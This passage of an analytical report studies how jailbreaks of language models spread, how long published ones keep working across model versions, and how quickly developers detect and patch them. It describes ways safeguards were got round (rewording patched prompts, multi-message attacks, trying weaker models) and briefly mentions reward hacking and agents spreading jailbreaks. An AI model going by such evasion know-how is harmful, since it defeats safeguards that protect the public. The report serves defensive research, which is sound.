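Unequal audiences also change the epidemic threshold. On a random network, a large outbreak becomes possible once the average number of people to whom a person passes the item exceeds

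c = 1 / (1 + (σ/k̄)²)

where k̄ is the average number of contacts and σ is their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is three times the average, c is only 0.1. A jailbreak that the average user passes to far fewer than one other person can still reach a large audience if it comes to a well-connected account before it dies out.

Goel, Anderson and colleagues simulated this process on a network of 25 million people. When each person who received an item passed it on to about 0.5 others on average, and follower counts were very unequal, the simulation roughly matched how often items became popular on Twitter, their average structural virality, and the weak relation between structural virality and size. It didn't reproduce the variety of shapes. The simulation shows that an item can become very popular with an R0 well below 1, though it doesn't prove that Twitter works this way.

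Evidence from elsewhere is similar. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that very large cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo owe their size mainly to broadcasting, and that the median ν for cascades of fewer than 3,000 people rises only from 1.97 to 2.26 as they grow. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) reports a median of 1.33 for tweets about the Irish abortion referendum and interprets such low scores as a sign of broadcasting. That median is weaker evidence of broadcasting than it seems, because every three-person tree has a ν of exactly 1.33, whether the second and third people both copied the first or the third copied the second.

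Some information also enters a platform from outside. *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), a survey, cites a finding that almost a third of the information on Twitter came directly from external sources. For jailbreaks, those sources could be a newspaper article or a prompt-sharing website, where thousands of people can copy a prompt from the same page without contacting one another.

Epidemic models are still useful for prediction. Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2018), in *Infectivity Enhances Prediction of Viral Cascades in Twitter*, used early retweets to estimate how infectious each item was, which improved their predictions of which items would go viral. A developer could try the same with the first posts of a jailbreak if they appeared on a platform the developer could observe.

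All of this evidence comes from ordinary content on open platforms, and much of it is more than ten years old. Jailbreaks also circulate in closed groups, where they may behave more like petitions. Goel, Anderson and colleagues suspect that petitions spread in longer chains because few large accounts promote them. Broadcasting still probably accounts for most of the users of the best-known jailbreaks. DAN 5.0, for example, reached a large audience within days through one popular tweet and press coverage. Such a jailbreak may circulate among a few people for weeks and then gain most of its users in a day, so an average growth rate would be a poor basis for deciding how quickly to patch it.

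### The nearest published models

The closest thing to an epidemic model of jailbreaks describes spread among AI agents, which are programs built on language models, rather than among people. *Agent Smith* (2024) simulates agents that chat in randomly chosen pairs, with half asking questions and half answering in each round. An agent counts as infected if it carries the jailbreak, which is hidden in an image, and also produces harmful questions or answers. The paper gives equations for infection and recovery, and according to its title, a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also uses an epidemic framework for groups of agents. Unlike people, agents pass the jailbreak on without deciding to, so these models can't supply values of β or γ for human users.

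Clymer and colleagues model human misuse but not how a jailbreak spreads. In their simulation, people with little expertise start trying to cause large-scale harm at random times. At some point, a universal jailbreak appears and makes the safeguards ineffective against all of them at once. Risk then rises gradually, because each attempt takes time, and crosses the developer's limit three months later. A developer that always corrected such problems within one month would therefore act in time.

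Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and the three months follow from the parameters they chose. They also assume that the jailbreak prompts no additional attempts, which is doubtful if it becomes famous. They accept that a one-month response would be too slow for harms that take only a few days. Their assumption of instant access is pessimistic, though, since a jailbreak that took weeks to reach these users would give the developer more time.

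### When use leads to detection

Every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the developer's systems and may give the jailbreak away. A classifier might flag the answer, for example, and an employee might then recognise the technique. Suppose each use has the same independent chance k of exposing the jailbreak. The chance that it is still unknown after n uses is (1 − k)^n, and adding these chances up for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected number of uses up to and including the one that exposes it:

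1 + (1 − k) + (1 − k)² + … = 1/k

If k is 1 in 10,000, the developer learns of the jailbreak after 10,000 uses on average. The rate of use doesn't appear in the formula. A popular jailbreak reaches its 10,000th use sooner, but the expected number of uses before detection is the same. If people then keep using the jailbreak u times a day until the developer blocks it D days later, the expected total is

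1/k + uD

The table compares two rates of use and two patch lags. The one-day lag matches the daily patch cycle that Clymer and colleagues gave their hypothetical developer, and the 18-day lag is close to the length of Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The calculation assumes that the model stays available, whereas nobody could use Claude Fable 5 during its suspension.

| Uses per day (u) | Patch lag (D) | Average time to detection | Uses before detection | Uses after detection | Total |
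|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 100 days | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 18 days | 100 days | 10,000 | 1,800 | 11,800 |
| 5,000 | 1 day | 2 days | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 5,000 | 18 days | 2 days | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Cutting the patch lag from 18 days to one prevents 85% of the uses of the popular jailbreak but only 14%, or 1,700, of the uses of the obscure one. Better detection helps more for the obscure jailbreak, where doubling k prevents 5,000 uses. More uses occur after detection than before it when the patch lag D is longer than 1/(ku), which is two days for the popular jailbreak and 100 days for the obscure one.

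Chance also makes individual jailbreaks vary widely around these averages. With k at 1 in 10,000, half of all jailbreaks would be exposed within about 6,900 uses, but one in twenty would survive roughly 30,000.

A constant k is the least realistic assumption. A classifier that misses a certain wording once will probably miss it again, so some jailbreaks are much easier to detect than others. If half of them had a k of 1 in 1,000 and the other half 1 in 100,000, the average number of uses before detection would be 50,500. Averaging the two values of k first would give only about 2,000, and the hard-to-detect jailbreaks account for nearly all of the difference.

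Developers can also find a jailbreak independently of its use, for instance by reading public forums. If they have a chance m of doing so each day, the expected number of uses before detection is approximately u/(ku + m). When m is 0.1, that is about 900 uses for the obscure jailbreak and 8,300 for the popular one. The result that speed doesn't matter before detection therefore holds only when developers discover jailbreaks solely through their use. It also fails if fast-spreading jailbreaks attract more attention per use, which would raise k.

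The formula also assumes that daily use stays level after detection and that the patch then stops all of it. If total use were instead growing exponentially at 0.4 per day, the expected total would be e^(0.4D)/k. With k at 1 in 10,000, that is about 14,900 uses for a one-day patch lag and 164,000 for a seven-day lag. Growth would slow as fewer potential users remained, but until then each day of delay would add more uses than the day before. After a partial patch, some use would continue indefinitely.

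No developer appears to have published a value for k. A developer could estimate it by having testers use known jailbreaks from ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and counting the uses before the team notices each one. The result would apply only to jailbreaks similar to those tested.

The number of uses is also an incomplete measure of harm. With an 18-day patch lag, the obscure jailbreak lasts 118 days on average and gets 11,800 uses. With a one-day lag, the popular one gets 15,000 uses but lasts only three days. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt at large-scale harm as serious only if a person spends more than two weeks on it. Someone planning such an attempt would get more help from the obscure jailbreak because it lasts longer.

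## Published jailbreaks retested on later models, 2023 to 2026

The most direct way to measure how long a jailbreak keeps working is to run the same prompt on successive versions of a model. OpenAI keeps dated versions of some models available to programmers after releasing newer ones, so researchers can test an old prompt on both old and new versions in the same week, with the same questions.

### The same 55 prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

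Shen and colleagues retested GPT-3.5 with five prompts from each of their 11 largest groups: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two chosen at random. In their main experiment, they combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, from malware to legal opinions, and asked each question five times, so each prompt's success rate is based on 1,950 answers. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups.

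| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large groups, mean ASR | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, mean ASR | Small groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The prompts mostly failed on the November version, though it was no stricter about the questions themselves. All three versions answered about 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the set includes subjects such as political lobbying that GPT-3.5 would usually discuss. On that November version, adding a typical jailbreak cut the chance of an answer from 0.416 to 0.103, and even the best of the 55 did only slightly better than asking directly.

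Shen and colleagues then gave the November version some of the failed prompts with harmless questions attached, such as the sum of 1 and 1, and it still refused. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Since the questions were harmless, the jailbreak text around them probably triggered the refusals. A separate filter could explain this, but so could new safety training that taught the model to refuse long role-play instructions.

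Mean ASR for the rare prompts in the smaller groups fell by 74% between June and November, compared with 85% for the large groups. This makes it less likely that OpenAI simply blocked a list of widely copied texts, because most of the rare prompts should then have kept working. Three of the 129 rare prompts still scored above 0.8, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT.

### What rewording recovered

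The safeguard depended partly on exact wording. When Shen and colleagues changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompt, its attack success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.517. The rate reached 0.778 with 5% of the words changed and 0.857 with 10%.

The average prompt recovered less. Its attack success rate was 0.388 with 5% of the words changed but only 0.279 with 10%, perhaps because heavier changes also damaged the instructions that made the prompts work. At best, rewording restored about half of the success rate the prompts had lost since June. OpenAI's changes must therefore have affected more than the prompts' exact wording.

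Finding a rewording that beat a prompt's earlier score took an average of seven to ten attempts, depending on the method. The most effective prompt needed between two and four. If the published rates come from the attempts that succeeded, they overstate what a single rewording would achieve. Still, ten attempts take little effort, so a user whose copied prompt stopped working in November 2023 had a fair chance of getting a partly working version back without inventing a new technique.

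### Why a half-life of 82 days is misleading

Of the 55 prompts, 39 had an ASR below 0.1 on the November version, and 16 (29.1%) did not. Suppose that all 55 worked on 13 June, 146 days earlier. With a constant hazard, the estimates are

λ = −ln(0.291) / 146 ≈ 0.00846 per day

t½ = 0.693 / 0.00846 ≈ 82 days

Most of the failures happened at once, when a user moved to a newer version. The half-life of 82 days is calculated correctly, but it misleadingly implies that half the prompts had failed by 3 September. For anyone still using the June version on that date, they would have worked about as well as before.

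The estimate also depends on the test dates. Measuring from 1 March would be just as reasonable, since the March results were much the same as June's, and would give a half-life of 140 days. Comparing only the March and June versions might have shown no failures, in which case the formula would have given an infinite half-life.

Some of the 55 prompts were probably below the ASR threshold of 0.1 before OpenAI changed anything. On the March version, 37 had an ASR above 0.8, including 15 above 0.95. Since the overall mean was 0.685, the other 18 must have averaged between about 0.10 and 0.32. If ten of the 39 prompts counted as failures started below the threshold, then 16 of the 45 that initially worked would have survived, and the half-life would be 98 days.

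Ten of the 11 groups contain prompts from after 13 June, and one group began only in August. Given how Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each group, at least 14 of the 55 must date from after the starting point of the calculation. Five date from after the November version came out. When one of those five failed on that version, it had never worked there, so no patch had stopped it from working.

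The threshold of 0.1 makes it easy for a prompt to count as surviving. None of the 55 prompts survived at a threshold of 0.5, so the constant-hazard formula can't give a half-life there. If the threshold is the rate for bare questions, at least one prompt survived, but most of the others would count as failures.

### When users actually moved to a new version

Users do not necessarily receive a new version on the date it carries. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a set of attacks every two weeks for *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* and found that all but one weakened on GPT-3.5 from 16 February 2024, while results on GPT-4 changed little.

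On that day, OpenAI switched the model that programmers received when they asked for GPT-3.5 without giving a date from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. The undated name for GPT-4 referred to a June 2023 version throughout. A program that used the undated GPT-3.5 name therefore ran on the June version for up to 248 days, including 102 days after the more resistant November version was available. The 82-day calculation assumes that all users moved on 6 November. People who used ChatGPT through its website may have changed versions on other dates.

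Chu and colleagues also saw small fluctuations after February, although the version's name stayed the same. They suspect that further minor updates caused them. In a retest that compares only two days, such fluctuations can look like a patch or hide a small one.

### Attacks written for each version

A fixed jailbreak prompt becomes less effective as developers learn about it, but an attacker can write a new one. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) found that fixed prompts obtained answers to 77.2% of questions on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 66.1% on the June version and 51.3% on the November version. Attacks written for each version obtained answers to more than 80% on all three.

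The fixed prompts came from Shen and colleagues' collection, yet they appear to have kept working better in this test, probably because of how it was scored. Takemoto counted a question as answered if any one of 24 prompts worked, so up to 23 could fail without lowering the score. He applied a similar standard without a jailbreak, asking each question up to 25 times, and the November version answered 34.4% of them. The old prompts still added about 17 percentage points to that.

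Chu and colleagues found the same contrast on a single model, Meta's Llama 3. Their best automated technique was still highly effective when it wrote prompts for Llama 3 itself, with an ASR of 0.88. When they reused prompts it had written for another model, Vicuna, the ASR was 0.36, slightly below the 0.39 they got by asking directly.

### FAR.AI's test of July 2026

In the most recent large test, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in the week of 13 July 2026 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. They assembled 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. They expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts, so in most cases they wrote new text based on the published idea. The results are therefore evidence of whether published techniques still work, but not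 of whether the original prompts do.

Each attack combined several techniques. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500 that experts had helped to choose. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

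| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

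Chance can't explain the gap between the two pairs of models. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.4%, by the type of 95% interval that Timm and colleagues use. The same type of interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from about 1.1% to 2.8%, and Grok's is higher.

The totals count combinations, many of which share the same parts, so the 448 that worked on Grok 4.5 are not 448 different techniques. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations above 100 million, even with restrictions on which techniques go together. If their random sample is representative, more than six million of those would be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, too many for a developer to block one text at a time.

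The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. It also says the $58 attack obtained harmful information in every field tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because an attack counted if it was universal in just one field, and the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.5.

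The two zeros don't cover attacks that search repeatedly for a weakness and adapt to the model's answers, which Timm and colleagues left out. Attacks of this kind kept working in the tests of 2023 and 2024. Claude Fable 5 had also returned from its suspension, with a fix, less than two weeks before it was tested, so its result applies to the repaired model and can't show how many published techniques would have worked at its launch in June.

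### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

Timm and colleagues also ran both searches on the previous version of Grok, which comes closer to a retest over time. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer version had at least as many as the older one, and the random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. xAI may have worked on biological weapons in particular, though an unrelated change in training could have had the same effect.

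F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, also found Grok 4.5 less secure than the older Grok 4.3. In the August 2026 edition of its security index, where a higher score means a more secure model, Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, the lowest of any model listed, and Grok 4.3 scored 70.28. Two of Anthropic's models scored above 97. A new version of a model can therefore make an old jailbreak useful again, even after the developer has blocked it.

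The earlier versions of the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test either. They were already resistant to these combinations, so the comparison can't show when that resistance began. To find out, researchers would need to run the same attacks on a longer series of versions.

FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them and to revise its set of attacks. The revisions will keep the test relevant, but later scores will be hard to compare with July's unless FAR.AI also keeps running the old attacks. Gray Swan (2026), another security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, and the tracker could have the same problem. Its launch announcement includes results only for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, so those results don't show how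 long jailbreaks last.

### What UK government testers found on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Skilled people have jailbroken models on which FAR.AI's search found nothing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

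FAR.AI did not find a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's updates may have made the model more resistant, or six hours of expert work may produce stronger attacks than any combination of FAR.AI's 67 techniques. Testing AISI's jailbreak on the final version would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. The news site Forkast reports that these jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them.

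Penligent adds that OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI had reported and took measures against them. If the measures worked, those jailbreaks were obsolete before most users could have tried them. However, that is OpenAI's own assessment, and AISI's success in every round suggests that stopping one attack did not prevent later ones.

The two sets of results are compatible. AISI's testers could adjust their attacks to the model's behaviour, whereas FAR.AI used fixed prompts. AISI also tested pre-launch versions and was looking for jailbreaks that would keep working throughout a long cyber task. GPT-5.6 Sol may resist nearly every attack built from public techniques even if an expert can jailbreak it within a day.

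The time an expert needs to break a model may therefore be a better measure of the strongest models' resistance than the number of old techniques that still work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI reported that his team had broken every system it tested, but the time required had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours on some models over six months. He attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards rather than more intelligent models. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

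### Whether the technique or the developer predicts survival

In early 2023, a jailbreak's success depended far more on the prompt than on the model. The 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had a mean attack success rate (ASR) between 0.555 and 0.685 on five models from four developers. Only Dolly, which lacked the safety training of models such as GPT-4, was much more vulnerable, at 0.870. On GPT-3.5 alone, 15 prompts had an ASR above 0.95, while another 18 averaged no more than about 0.32.

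For copied prompts, this had reversed by 2024. Chu and colleagues tested three of the most popular entries from JailbreakChat on eight models.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | No jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| ChatGLM3 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
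| Llama 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

In an analysis of variance of the 24 jailbreak results in this table, the model accounts for 88% of the variation and the prompt for 4%. The remaining 8% comes from particular pairings of model and prompt, such as the second prompt's poor result on GPT-4. Like the November version of GPT-3.5, Meta's three models were less likely to answer a question with one of these prompts than without it.

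Chu and colleagues ran 12 attacks, including several that write or revise prompts automatically, on all eight models. By the same calculation, the attack accounted for 36% of the variation across these tests, the model for 34% and the pairing of the two for 30%. Knowing the model was therefore enough to predict fairly well how a popular copied prompt would perform, but not how an attack that could adapt would perform. These shares depend on which models and attacks the researchers included. The three copied prompts were also all popular and broadly similar, so differences between them could explain little of the variation.

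FAR.AI's results strengthen the case that the developer matters more than the technique. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the weaker models, expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But expertise mostly made better use of weaknesses that the developers had left open, as the experts succeeded most where random search had also done well. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five fields, the rank correlation between the two methods' success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

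For published techniques in 2026, the developer is the better predictor, but knowing only the developer can mislead. xAI's record varied by field and version. Settings also matter. Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, which has the model work through a problem before answering, cut the ASR of attacks spread over several messages by almost 45 percentage points.

In Cisco's comparison of 15 models, the attack success rate (ASR) also depended heavily on whether the attack was a single message or a conversation. GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 2.74% for single messages and 24.68% for conversations, while Gemini 3 Pro had 18.10% and 73.35%. GPT-5.4 was more resistant in both tests, but a forecast based only on single messages would have badly underestimated the risk for both models. The gap exceeded 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and some of them did better in conversations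 than against single messages.

An attacker who wants help from any capable model can try the same technique on several and use the one with the weakest safeguards. The technique keeps working for that attacker until the last suitable model blocks it, so how long it works on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't matter while Grok 4.5 still gives the answer.

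## How fast a developer can retrain its filters

Retraining a classifier is usually a developer's fastest lasting fix, and the training itself can require only modest computing power. Piet and colleagues trained their detector, a language model with three billion parameters, on one type of graphics processor that any large developer has in large numbers. Much of the delay probably comes from the work before and after training.

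### From a new jailbreak to an updated filter

The developer first has to notice the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, lists three ways to do this. Slower, more accurate classifiers examine conversations afterwards, so they don't delay the user. Outside researchers report jailbreaks for a reward. Specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for Anthropic.

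Next, the developer generates many variants of the example, because a classifier trained on the original text alone might learn to recognise little else. In *Rapid Response*, a language model summarised the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and then wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per technique.

The developer then retrains the classifier on these variants together with harmless requests. Without the harmless ones, the classifier could learn to block anything long or oddly phrased.

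The retrained classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold blocks more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests. *Rapid Response* set the threshold for its retrained classifiers to keep the refusal rate at its previous level. Anthropic chose a larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models and says that model's classifiers may change with feedback.

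Checking for false positives takes a fair amount of data. If a classifier flags none of 6,000 harmless requests, the developer can be about 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below 0.05%. A large service receives that many requests quickly, but somebody must still decide whether the requests the classifier flags are really harmless.

Finally, the developer has to install the new classifier everywhere it offers the model, including on other companies' platforms. Mistakes can happen at this stage too, as with the configuration problem during the testing of GPT-5.5.

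### What a single example is worth

*Rapid Response* (November 2024) compared five ways of updating defences against jailbreaks. It tested six published jailbreak techniques on three models that developers have since replaced, each with a classifier screening its input. Retraining the classifier worked best. After the classifier had seen one example of each technique, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same techniques and by 93.6% for altered versions of them.

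Text-matching rules that a language model wrote and refined also cut the attack success rate more than fifteenfold for the observed techniques. They lost much more of their effect on altered versions of those techniques, as one would expect of a defence that looks for particular strings.

The generated variants accounted for much of the classifier's improvement. Retraining it on the observed examples alone, repeated to fill the training set, resulted in an average attack success rate of 12% across both kinds of attack, compared with about 1.3% when the full set of variants was used. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced the attack success rate by about 40%.

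"Rapid" here means that the defence needs few examples. The experiment didn't measure how long a developer takes to respond. It also assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, so it didn't test how hard a jailbreak is to notice. The altered attacks came from a fixed test set, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way around it.

Anthropic adopted the method for its own classifiers in May 2025. *Rapid Poison* (2026) has since found that attackers can corrupt the retraining data so that a classifier blocks harmless requests or misses jailbreaks.

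To show why adaptive filters are needed, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an existing classifier, LlamaGuard-8B, on three kinds of jailbreak. The classifier caught 50% of the attacks that hid a request in role-play or harmless-looking instructions, 20% of those that used program code and 12% of those that used encoded text.

### Ten months of jailbreaks in order

How often a classifier needs retraining depends on how quickly jailbreaks change. To study this, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from their vote-based simulation of JailbreakChat's users, with ten draws for each day. The other 900 came from the relabelled collection of Shen and colleagues. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

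Nearly all the jailbreaks lacked a harmful request, so the researchers added a different one to each. They trained a detector on jailbreaks from the first month and tested it on those from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The researchers also retrained the detector every week. In one version, they supplied the correct label for every new request. In the other, the current detector labelled the week's requests, and the researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were all correct.

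| Detector, after one month of human-labelled data | Missed at a 1% false positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Retraining cut misses by more than 90% at the stricter false positive rate, and using human labels had no measurable advantage. In the last month of data, the filter missed 0.3% whether it was retrained monthly or weekly.

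Patching speed seems to have mattered little for most of these prompts. Even the detector that was never retrained caught about 96% of jailbreaks over nine months, so most new prompts must have resembled those from the first month. A filter could block such prompts before anybody reported them.

The schedule mattered more when the researchers started with only one week of human-labelled data. The next table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a 0.3% false positive rate.

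| Retraining schedule, after one week of human-labelled data | With human labels | With its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Monthly | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |

A detector that was never retrained missed 4.5% of jailbreaks under the same conditions. At a 1% false positive rate, however, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels was worse than no retraining, missing 2.5% of jailbreaks compared with 2.0%. When a detector misses a jailbreak, this method labels it as harmless and trains the next detector on that wrong label. A good initial detector makes few such mistakes.

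Misses also rose, from 0.2% to 2.2%, when the researchers tried to save money by limiting weekly retraining to the half of the data the detector was least certain about.

### Testing what a suspect text unlocks

Retraining a detector on its own labels can't help much with a technique it fails to detect. Piet and colleagues therefore developed a second method, active monitoring, which looks for the effect of a jailbreak rather than its wording.

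The system starts with answers that an automatic moderation tool flags as harmful. A language model then splits the user's text into the suspected exploit and the harmful request, which it did correctly in 95% of trials. The system replaces the request with ten known harmful ones, each from a different category of harm, and runs the ten new prompts. If the answers cover at least five categories, the system labels the text a universal jailbreak.

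Counting categories helps distinguish a universal jailbreak from a text that works for only one purpose. A long story written to draw out violent content may keep producing violence whatever request the system inserts, so all ten answers fall into the same category. A universal jailbreak produces a different kind of harmful answer each time.

On the 2023 data, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a 1% false positive rate, which is worse than the retrained detector. But active monitoring did better on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. Among those that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

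A developer could use active monitoring to find new techniques and the classifier to block them. The monitoring wouldn't prevent the first harmful answer, because it needs that answer as evidence. It also runs up to ten extra prompts for every suspect text, so the researchers applied it only after the moderation tool had flagged something.

### Why a real service would be harder

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. But real users rewrite prompts that fail, and rewording old prompts restored some of their success on GPT-3.5. The data also exclude jailbreaks spread over several messages and those written for a single purpose. The detector's low miss rate therefore applies to copied, reusable texts, which are the easiest kind for a detector to learn.

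Vote sampling also makes the task easier. The 3,000 draws from JailbreakChat came from only 74 different texts, so each text appears about 40 times on average, with different harmful requests attached. Once a detector has learned a popular text, every later copy it catches raises its score. The score is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many attempts a filter would stop, but a poor measure of how many new techniques it would recognise. The 4.2% of jailbreaks that the original detector missed might come from as few as four texts of average popularity.

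It is also unclear how many new prompts reached JailbreakChat late in the year. Piet and colleagues say that the site was maintained from early 2023 to 2024, but its last prompts in Shen and colleagues' data date from May 2023. Shen and colleagues may have stopped collecting prompts before the site stopped adding them. If additions slowed after May, much of the later change in the data came from votes shifting among existing prompts, and a detector would have had little new to learn.

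The data also contains an unrealistic proportion of jailbreaks, about one request in six. If the proportion on a public service were one in 10,000, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about ten harmless requests for every jailbreak it caught. Retraining the detector on its own labels would then add all eleven requests to the training data as jailbreaks. A developer could avoid this by having people or a stronger model check the flagged requests, but this would add time and cost to each update.

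### What a 24-hour patch has to achieve

Clymer and colleagues assume a much faster schedule in their safety case, a structured argument that a hypothetical AI assistant poses an acceptably low risk. In their scenario, the developer updates both the classifiers and the main model every 24 hours. The new training data include jailbreaks caught by the output classifier, posted online or submitted by researchers for a reward. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets once an amateur could afford them.

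This schedule is meant to limit how many useful answers someone can get from a jailbreak. In the example, experts judge that an amateur planning large-scale harm would benefit from at most three answers a day. If the developer blocks every jailbreak within a day of its first use, the amateur gets about three useful answers before having to find another jailbreak.

A hired tester with a universal jailbreak could rush through the whole list of test questions before the next daily update, so during testing the developer updates the safeguards after every three successful answers, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. If testers find too few jailbreaks to show how well patching works, the developer edits each one into several versions and gives these to different testers.

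A daily update won't work unless the developer also notices jailbreaks quickly. If noticing takes two weeks and the patch takes a day, the amateur has 15 days and can get 45 useful answers at three a day. The update must also stop the technique, since someone who can restore access by changing a few words will keep getting answers at the same rate.

Updating the main model daily is the least plausible part, because safety training usually lags new jailbreaks by months. A developer might get a similar result by updating only the classifiers, if the classifiers could block the technique on their own.

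The one-month limit in the same safety case is a deadline for reducing the risk by any means, including restricting access to the assistant, whereas 24 hours is how often the developer retrains.

### Developers' stated patch times

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that adjusting the classifiers without major changes to the system "can often be done in 1-10 days". More sophisticated attacks may require new defences, which would take weeks to months. The timing depends partly on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, and how a fix would affect legitimate users.

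Anthropic's other report from the same month gives a slightly different target of strengthening its classifiers within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, depending on the threat.

| Interval | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Clymer and colleagues | Assumption about a hypothetical developer |
| One week or one month | Piet and colleagues | Retraining schedules tested on data from 2023 |
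| 1–10 days | Anthropic, safeguards report | What the company says it can often do |
| Days to weeks | Anthropic, activation report | The company's aim |
| Weeks to months | Anthropic, safeguards report | The company's estimate for fixes that need new defences |

None of these intervals was measured from the dates of jailbreak reports and fixes. Anthropic's 1–10 days may also cover only the adjustment, not the time needed to notice the jailbreak.

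The figures apply to a narrow set of jailbreaks. Anthropic built these safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. A developer could take much longer to block a prompt that gets a chatbot to swear or write explicit fiction, or could never block it.

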